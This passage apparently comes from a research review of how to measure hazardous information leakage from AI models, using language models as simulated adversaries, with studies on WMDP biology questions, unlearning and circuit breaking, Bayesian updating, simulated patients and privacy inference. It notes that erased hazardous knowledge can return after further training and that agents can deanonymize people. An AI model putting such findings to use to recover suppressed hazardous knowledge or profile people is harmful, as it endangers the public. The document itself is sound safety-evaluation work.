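Convincing but wrong text is a useful third condition. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 arithmetic word problems with passages that conflicted with the correct solutions. The model's token-based confidence in its own answers rose from 0.22 to 0.74, while its accuracy fell from 10 to 3 per cent. IIL depends on the probability of the correct option, so it wouldn't count that rise in confidence as a leak, but an evaluator who tracked only confidence would.

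In the 2025 version, Glukhov and colleagues also reported the share of initially wrong answers that became right. This measure is easier to understand than IIL but has the same problem. If a stand-in's second answers were random guesses among four options, a quarter of its wrong answers would become right. Three quarters of its right answers would also become wrong, which this measure doesn't count. The change in total accuracy counts both, so it would show that the stand-in had learned nothing.

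Another of the 2025 results is hard to explain without a placebo. One of the four answering models was a version of Llama-3.1-70B from which the researchers had tried to erase hazardous knowledge. Its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions was 44 per cent, against 82 per cent for the original, yet the stand-ins gained about as much on average. Perhaps the altered model retained the ordinary biology that the stand-ins asked about, which is the explanation most relevant to safety. But some of the gain may have come from reading any responses at all, whatever their content.

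### Refusals and remembered answers

A stand-in that refuses to work on a hazardous question will show little leakage, whether or not the responses would help a willing person. Glukhov and colleagues recommend a stand-in that has little safety training, follows instructions and reasons well. Llama-3.1-8B has had safety training, but they report that Mistral-7B has not. An evaluator who has to use a safety-trained model can count its refusals and report the leakage with and without those runs. The evaluator can also test the model on a matching set of harmless questions of similar difficulty. If it gains much more from responses about the harmless subject, its unwillingness to work on the hazardous one is a likely cause.

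WMDP has been public since 2024, so the training data of newer stand-ins may include its questions and answers. A stand-in that has memorized an answer already gives it a high probability, which a response can't raise much, so the answering model looks safer than it is. If the stand-in has only partly memorized the answer, a response may trigger recall of the rest, which makes the answering model look more dangerous than it is. Questions written after the stand-in's training ended avoid both problems. Questions about invented facts, such as the combination of a safe that doesn't exist, also work when the aim is only to test how well a stand-in extracts information from a response.

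An evaluator may also want to know whether the stand-in worked out the answer or found it stated outright. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this problem in a different setting, where a weaker model reads part of a stronger model's reasoning. The researchers removed credit whenever that part already gave the answer. For two multiple-choice tests, they detected such cases using another language model's next-token probabilities for the letters A to D and N. The detector was moderately accurate, with F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of 0.75 and 0.70 on sentences the researchers had labelled by hand.

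When measuring leakage, removing the credit for stated answers would be a mistake, since a stated answer is the most obvious kind of leak. But reporting the two groups separately would be informative, because if nearly all the leakage comes from stated answers, a filter that checks each response for forbidden content might catch most of it.

### Whether language models update coherently

The theorems about expected IIL assume an adversary whose posteriors average to its prior. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) tests a closely related property, whether models follow Bayes' theorem. In one example, the hypotheses are that a speaker's favourite author is Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is that the speaker prefers reading social observers.

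They used separate copies of a model to read three things from its token probabilities: how likely it considers each author before the evidence, how likely it considers the evidence given each author, and how likely it considers each author after the evidence. Bayes' theorem links the three:

log (posterior odds) − log (prior odds) = log (likelihood ratio)

The left side is the update the model makes, and the right side is the update its own probabilities imply. Imran and colleagues use the name Bayesian Coherence Coefficient for the correlation between the two sides over 6,460 cases in ten categories. A perfectly coherent model would have a correlation of 1. A line fitted through the points would also have a slope of 1, because the model's updates would be the right size.

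| Model | Parameters, billions | Correlation | Slope | Updates in the right direction, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3, smaller | 1.24 | 0.658 | 0.381 | 73.8 |
| Llama 3, larger | 8.03 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8 |

The larger Llama model is Llama 3.1 8B before training as an assistant. Glukhov and colleagues used the assistant version as a stand-in. A quarter of the base model's updates went in the wrong direction, judged by its own probabilities, and the rest were generally too small. The slope was 0.457, so evidence that should multiply the odds by eight multiplies them by only about 2.6.

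A stand-in that updates too little would understate what a response reveals. Suppose it gives Jupiter a 25 per cent chance of being the answer, then reads a reply that is ten times as likely if the answer is Jupiter as if it is any other planet. Under Bayes' theorem, the probability of Jupiter rises to 77 per cent, an IIL of 1.25 bits. If the stand-in updates with a slope of 0.457, meaning its log-odds shift by 0.457 times the Bayesian amount, the probability rises to only 49 per cent, an IIL of 0.47 bits.

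That calculation may exaggerate the problem. Imran and colleagues suspect that the slopes are low because their pieces of evidence were much less probable, as strings of words, than the hypotheses. Errors in the estimated likelihoods would also flatten the line. They tested no model trained as an assistant and none above 15 billion parameters. Coherence rose strongly with size across the models they tested (a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters). Today's largest models may therefore do much better, but extending the trend that far is a guess. They also caution that token probabilities may not be the beliefs a model acts on.

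*Martingale Score* (2025) describes a test that needs no likelihoods. If an adversary updates coherently, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next update from the prior alone. The score measures how strongly the prior predicts that direction. The researchers are mainly looking for entrenchment, in which a model that already favours an answer favours it more after thinking, whatever it finds.

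Entrenchment, where a stand-in becomes more confident in the answers it already favours, inflates measured leakage. Suppose a stand-in gives the right option a probability of 60 per cent on half the questions and 20 per cent on the other half, where it favours a wrong option. After it reads responses that contain nothing useful, these probabilities move to 90 per cent and 5 per cent. It answers the same number of questions correctly as before, but the average IIL is 0.21 bits. A placebo would also reveal this inflation.

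The test has to track the probability of a fixed option, such as the first, rather than the correct one, because answers from a well-informed model raise the correct option's probability on average, even for a perfect reasoner. An overconfident prior can also make updates predictable, because good evidence tends to reduce that confidence, so a poor score doesn't always mean the updating is faulty.

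*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same principle to a model that reads its own earlier answers. Those answers contain no new information, so the model's later probabilities, given the answers so far, should on average equal its current ones. Evaluators could use this as a control that requires very few resources. If a stand-in's probabilities drift on average when it rereads its own answers, part of the change after it reads another model's responses is probably drift as well.

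In Kim and colleagues' experiments, confidence rose with supporting text for both models, all three question sets and all three measures of confidence, as Bayes' theorem requires. Irrelevant text usually changed confidence too, although it should not have. When they varied how trustworthy a supporting passage was, for example by attributing it to an authority or to an anonymous post, stated confidence was significantly higher for the stronger passages (P = 0.015), but token-based confidence was not (P = 0.758). A stand-in whose confidence is measured from token probabilities may therefore give similar weight to a reliable reply and a rumour, which a sensible human adversary would not do.

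### Measurements with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated Glukhov and colleagues' measurement on hazardous questions with 2026 models. Their answering models and stand-ins all date from 2024 or were modified from models of that year, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones that produced the 0.95 and 0.59.

The closest newer work uses harmless secrets. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) adapts a party game in which a player hints at a secret word without giving it away. A model receives a category, a list of up to 12 words and the secret word, and writes a message of at most five words. If the secret is "hat", "rabbit" is a good message, because someone who knows the secret will think of a magician and others may not.

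A language model that hasn't been given the secret then reads the message and assigns a probability to every word on the list. Avsian and Heck take these probabilities from the first token, rescale them and randomize the order of the options. They apply the correction for guessing to the secret's probability, set any negative result to zero and multiply by 100. To test whether the message was useful, they give another reader the secret and have it pick the message out from five decoys. The table gives averages over 1,394 games and three readers.

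| Source of the message | Leakage | Usefulness to someone who knows the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Synonym of the category | 7.6 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.9 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2 | 88.4 |
| Synonym of the secret | 71.0 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.4 | 98.5 |

The random word is a placebo, and its leakage of 7.9 is almost certainly an effect of the scoring. A reader who learns nothing from the message and bets everything on one of 12 words will be right in one game out of 12 on average, scoring 100 in that game and, because negative scores become zero, 0 in the other 11. The average is 8.3, but it would be zero if negative scores counted. Gemini 3.1 Pro's leakage of 11.9 is therefore only about 4 points above that of an uninformative message, and its messages were also of little use to someone who knew the secret.

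All three readers scored the same messages, so this is the fixed-transcript design that the 2024 experiment lacked. The readers ranked the message writers by leakage in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99), and their leakage scores had an average standard deviation of only 4.8 points. This suggests that comparisons between answering models can hold when the stand-in changes. But the three readers are all fairly large models, and they start with similar priors over a short list of common words. Hazardous questions have no such list of possible answers, and readers don't start with similar priors about them.

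The readers (Mixtral-8x7B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B) are also older than several of the models whose messages they read, so they may miss hints that a stronger reader would catch. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gives an example of a signal that a reader picks up but misinterprets. Seven models wrote stories while holding a secret word, and a reader then chose between two candidate words. The reader chose correctly 64 to 79 per cent of the time for five of the models, but only 42 per cent of the time for GPT-5.4, whose signal the researchers describe as inverted. An adversary who discovered this could pick the other word and be right 58 per cent of the time. IIL would mostly count the reader's wrong choices as no leak.

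The question format also changed the ranking of the models. When the reader had to name the word without a list of candidates, it was correct for 47 per cent of the stories by Claude Opus and 27 per cent of those by Llama. When it chose between two candidates, it was correct for 78 per cent of the Claude Opus stories and 79 per cent of the Llama stories.

An evaluator can also replace the language-model reader with a Bayesian calculation. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) does this for a similar word game between copies of GPT-4o, estimating from web-search counts how likely each hint was for each candidate word and then applying Bayes' theorem. The calculation always updates coherently, but its likelihoods are only as accurate as the counts. The entropy of its posterior fell as more hints came in, but hints after the first barely increased how often the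 secret was the top candidate. An entropy measure would therefore count the later hints as leaks, even though they gave almost no help to an adversary with only one guess.

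## Whether simulated adversaries predict human ones

The three readers in Avsian and Heck's word game, all language models, ranked the message writers in almost the same order. But language models could agree with each other and still disagree with people. How much that matters depends on what an evaluator uses a simulated adversary for.

Suppose people open 5 per cent of a set of practice locks without help, 10 per cent with assistant A and 20 per cent with assistant B, while a simulated adversary opens 40, 60 and 80 per cent. The simulation greatly overestimates human performance, so it would be useless for checking a threshold such as OpenAI's, which depends on how much real novices gain. But it correctly shows that both assistants help and that B helps more, which is enough for a provider choosing between them. A simulated adversary that already had the knowledge to open the locks might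 score 95 per cent in all three conditions, which would not show whether the assistants help people or which one helps more.

### Real and simulated patients

The most complete comparison of simulated users with real ones comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a preregistered trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering.

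The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition, per cent | Chose the right level of care, per cent |
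|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| Simulated users with the models | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| People with the models | under 34.5 | under 44.2 |
| People without the models | under 49 | about 43 |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with the models (95 per cent interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies the "under 49" in the table. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care.

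The models' knowledge was lost at two points. First, a relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73 per cent of the conversations, mostly because people hadn't passed on enough of the scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only some of the necessary information, and only seven of those 16 people added symptoms later. Second, when a relevant condition did come up, people left it out of their final answer about half the time or more. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 39 per cent were correct, which is barely better than picking at random from the suggestions.

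Bean and colleagues then replaced the people with copies of GPT-4o. They told each copy that it was a patient with no medical knowledge and had to answer the same two questions with help from one of the three models. They ran 300 conversations, ten for each pairing of scenario and model.

The simulation overestimated how often real people would choose the right level of care. Simulated patients using the models chose it about as often as the models alone did, whereas the accuracy of real people using the models was at least 12 percentage points lower than that of the models alone.

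The study had no simulated control group, so it can't show whether simulation gets the sign of the effect right. But an evaluator who saved money by simulating only the people with models, and compared them with the real control group, would have got the sign wrong. The models would have seemed to raise the share of people naming a relevant condition from under 49 per cent to about 61 per cent, when they actually lowered it.

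The trial was a poor test of ranking because people did about equally well with all three models. Bean and colleagues instead checked whether the scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were also easy for people. For the level of care, people scored only two or three points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, and the relationship was clearly above zero only for GPT-4o. There was no relationship for naming conditions. Each estimate rests on ten scenarios, so a moderately good predictor could have looked this bad by chance.

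The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 pairings, they chose the right level of care all ten times or never. Small differences in what real people write can greatly change a model's advice. Two participants described the same headache to GPT-4o in similar words, but only one mentioned that it had come on suddenly. The model told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. An evaluator can't use a simulated adversary that gets the same result on every run to estimate how many human adversaries would succeed.

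Studies of customer-service agents found similar problems. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated shoppers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the language model that played the shopper changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulation underestimated the agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people and describes the simulated users as too cooperative and lacking realistic frustration, which raised the agents' success rates above those they achieved with people.

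### How much carries over from medicine to misuse

The direction of the medical result doesn't carry over to biology. In the novice trial by Zhang and colleagues, people with models did far better on written biology questions than people with web search alone. One likely reason is that the medical control group could use good public websites written for worried patients, and nobody writes such pages for hazardous questions.

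The tasks also differ. A patient has to notice which symptoms matter and report them, which is hard for someone who doesn't know what is wrong, whereas an adversary usually knows what they want to find out. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 to imagine an illness, while a real adversary might spend months learning how to get useful answers. The trial also used models from 2024, and Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on what newer models might do. So the trial is a poor guide to how much a determined adversary would gain.

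The medical result is better evidence about the method of simulating people, since the failure does not seem specific to medicine. The biology trial also found that people often got less out of the models than the models could do alone. A simulated adversary that passes on every detail and accepts every good suggestion will miss this loss.

### Telling a capable model to be ignorant

GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7 per cent of cases when it answered directly. When it played a patient with no medical knowledge, it did so in about 61 per cent. The role therefore had some effect, although part of the drop may have come from the conversation itself. To test how well models can set aside what they know, it helps to have questions on which their simulated ignorance can be compared with real ignorance.

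In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can ignore what they know by giving nine of them about 470 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments. Some questions were settled before the earliest training cutoff among the models, and the rest after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only what was known before January 2023. If the instruction worked, the models would forecast the earlier events no better than the later ones.

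The instruction closed 48 per cent of the gap overall. It closed 91 per cent for business questions but only 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data covered elections and wars so heavily. Harder questions in the later set can't explain much of the gap, because human forecasters' average Brier score (the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome) differed by only 0.011 between the two sets. With the instruction, the gap was still 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for models trained to reason at length.

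For the reasoning models, 98.8 per cent of the written reasoning made no reference to later events. An evaluator who read that reasoning to check a stand-in's ignorance would therefore have been reassured by the models that did worst. There were only three reasoning models, so the difference between the two groups is suggestive at best, but the finding that written reasoning can fail to show what a model knows doesn't depend on that difference.

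A model's hidden knowledge can make measured leakage too low or too high. Suppose a real novice gives Jupiter a probability of 25 per cent in the planet quiz, but a model playing a novice can't get below 60 per cent. If a reply settles the question, the IIL is 2 bits for the novice and only 0.74 for the model, which understates the leakage. Or suppose the model starts at 25 per cent, then reads a reply that mentions planets but says nothing useful, stops playing the novice and gives Jupiter 90 per cent. The IIL would be 0.9 × log₂ (0.9 ÷ 0.25), or 1.66 bits, even though the reply revealed nothing. A placebo would catch the second error but not the first.

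Models playing a character also use facts from their instructions that the character shouldn't know. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 scenes in which a character couldn't hear or understand something that the model could read. In one, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears someone say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in a warehouse, then tells a companion about it. Each scene was paired with another that had a different hidden fact, and how often characters mentioned the other scene's fact gave a baseline for lucky guesses. Across 11 freely downloadable models, characters used information from speech they couldn't understand 67 percentage points more often than this baseline, and from speech they couldn't hear 72 points more often. When asked directly, most of the models could correctly state what the character had perceived.

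Five of the six commercial models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed within 1 point of the baseline, and Claude Opus 5.5 within about 5. So a current model can play a character who doesn't know something the model knows. But changing the format of the scene raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a simulated adversary that doesn't use the model's extra knowledge in one prompt won't use it in another.

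Removing the hidden fact from the model's input was the most reliable remedy in Zhang's tests, and it reduced the average for the downloadable models from 61 points to zero. This doesn't help with a subject the model learned in training, because that knowledge isn't in the prompt.

Researchers who simulate school pupils face the same difficulty. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the competence paradox, in which a capable model produces fluent work that a struggling learner wouldn't. *StudentSim* (2026) cites evidence that simulated students differ from real ones in how many problems they solve and which mistakes they make. It trains each simulator on one real learner's records and tests it on that learner's held-out records. Evaluators of hazardous information leakage could try this with the half-hourly answers from human uplift trials, although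 a few dozen participants would provide little training data.

### Models that never learned the subject

A model can also be ignorant because its training text left the subject out. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents about hazardous biology, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, or 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. They found no loss of unrelated abilities.

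The filtered models could still find an answer in an abstract they were given, as a good stand-in should. The researchers also tried circuit breaking, which trains a model that has learned a subject to scramble its own internal processing of that subject. Those models did badly even when given the answer, so a circuit-broken stand-in would show no leakage from a reply that contained the full answer. They also quickly regained their knowledge after further training on ordinary encyclopaedia text, which shows that it had been hidden rather than removed, while the filtered models still lacked it.

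The filtered models are still a limited substitute for a person. The abstracts contained the answers, so the test shows that the models can find an answer in text they are given. It doesn't show that they can work one out by combining several replies that each leave it out. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model reached about 50 per cent on WMDP's biology questions, and they didn't train any of the models to hold a conversation. The models could process a fixed transcript, but they would be poor at choosing what to ask. Their training also covered other subjects extensively, which makes them more like a well-read person who hasn't studied this one than a typical beginner.

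Real adversaries are often misinformed rather than ignorant, and misinformation is harder to simulate than ignorance. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the biology papers to contain false information and mixed them into the training text. This didn't reliably lower the models' scores on the subject, and it often raised the scores of filtered models. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology was enough to help the models exploit clues in the multiple-choice questions.

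Those clues directly affect simulated adversaries. The table shows the accuracy of an unfiltered model and a strictly filtered one, both on the 405 WMDP biology questions that other models could answer from the options alone and on the remaining questions.

| | Answerable from the options | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Filtered | 49.1 | 34.7 |

A stand-in that was not trained on the subject gets half of the first group right before reading any replies, so these questions leave little room to measure how much the replies help. Filtering lowered accuracy by 24 points on the questions with obvious clues and by only 8.5 on the others. If exploiting the clues took no knowledge, we would expect a smaller drop on the questions that have them. More likely, some of the clues help only readers who know a little biology, or the questions with clues are also easier.

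These models may be most useful in pairs. The filtered and unfiltered models have the same design and the same amount of training, so an evaluator could give both the same transcript and see how much the missing background changes what they learn. The human trials haven't made this comparison. Repeating the comparison for another subject would be expensive, because the computing contract for O'Brien and colleagues' training runs came to $476,000.

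### Inferring facts about people

Privacy researchers have also compared models with people at inferring facts that a text doesn't state. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 Reddit profiles and asked nine models to infer eight facts about each writer, such as age, income and location. In one invented example, the writer complains about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

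GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 per cent of the time, and one of its first three 95.2 per cent. It was most accurate on the writer's sex (97.8 per cent) and least accurate on income (62.5 per cent, from only 40 cases). Staab and colleagues describe this as close to human performance at a hundredth of the cost and 240 times the speed, which would reduce the roughly 112 hours people spent labelling the profiles to about half an hour.

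The study did not test GPT-4 against people. The researchers made the answer key themselves by reading the profiles, so the 85.5 per cent measures how often GPT-4 agreed with them, and they would score 100 per cent by definition. If the model was right and the researchers were wrong, it lost a point, and if both made the same mistake, it gained one. The researchers also had more information, since they could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the harder cases. GPT-4 could not see the forum names, yet it inferred many of the 51 facts that the researchers could establish only from them. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can draw the inferences a careful person draws, but it doesn't show which of the two is better.

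The researchers also rated how hard each fact was to infer, from 1 to 5. GPT-4 scored 85.0, 78.2, 77.9, 84.2 and 69.2 per cent on the five levels. Its accuracy fell as the rated difficulty rose, except at level 4, where people often had to look up something obscure that the model already knew. This is a much better match than the simulated patients achieved, although it compares a model's success with people's opinions about difficulty. It also suggests that a model standing in for a human adversary will make questions that depend on obscure facts look easier than they are for people.

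Staab and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could draw out such facts in conversation, but for ethical reasons they used simulated users instead of real people. GPT-4 played both roles, and the chatbot found the right fact in 59.2 per cent of cases. The researchers call this similar to the result for real profiles and take it as a sign that the simulated users were realistic. That seems generous, since accuracy on location was 60.3 per cent with simulated users and 86.2 per cent with real text. The result for the hardest real cases, on which they modelled the simulated users, was closer, at 69.2 per cent.

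Newer models do more of the work themselves. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, report that an agent with internet access can match pseudonymous accounts to real people. In their tests on collections of text, the best language-model method found up to 68 per cent of the true matches with 90 per cent of its claimed matches correct, and the best older method found almost none. They write that the agent matches "what would take hours for a dedicated human investigator". This describes the effort saved, but showing whether people find the same matches would require a sample of investigators to work on the same accounts.

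### The case for and against stand-ins

In privacy, a language model may be the most realistic adversary, because anyone who wants to profile thousands of people will use one. The same could become true of hazardous questions as agents take over more of the steps between asking a question and using the answer. A simulated adversary that never gives up or forgets a reply represents an agent working for a student fairly well, even if it is a poor substitute for the student in a trial. To simulate such an agent, the evaluator has to pick the strongest model that the adversary could run and that wouldn't refuse.

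Using stand-ins also avoids teaching people dangerous information. A human trial on a truly hazardous question would give its participants the answer, whereas an evaluator can delete a model's transcript. An evaluator can also rerun a stand-in on every new version of a system, and human trials could not keep up with that pace. Cost is a much stronger reason to use stand-ins for laboratory work, where each participant may need months of supervised sessions, than for short written tasks. Bean and colleagues' participants, for example, received about £2,900 in total, far less than it costs to train a filtered model.

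The main objection to using a language model as a simulated adversary is that it can't do physical work, so its answers to questions don't measure the practical skill that novices needed in the laboratory trial. Even on written tasks, it will tend to overstate what an ordinary person gains, because it reads everything and gives the assistant all the relevant information.

A provider that wants to show that leakage is small can tolerate an overestimate. If a simulated adversary that never tires or loses focus learns nothing, a human probably won't learn much either. But this holds only if the simulated adversary reasons at least as well as the people it replaces. Glukhov and colleagues used small models, and a specialist might see a connection that those models missed.

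The sensible compromise is to run a simulated adversary alongside every human trial and check whether it would have predicted the result. Testing whether it ranks systems correctly requires trials that compare several systems separately. A random ranking of three systems would match the human order one time in six, so agreement on three is weak evidence. With five systems, the chance is one in 120. The existing trials can't provide this comparison because the three models in the medical trial performed too similarly to rank, and the novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial could switch freely between models.
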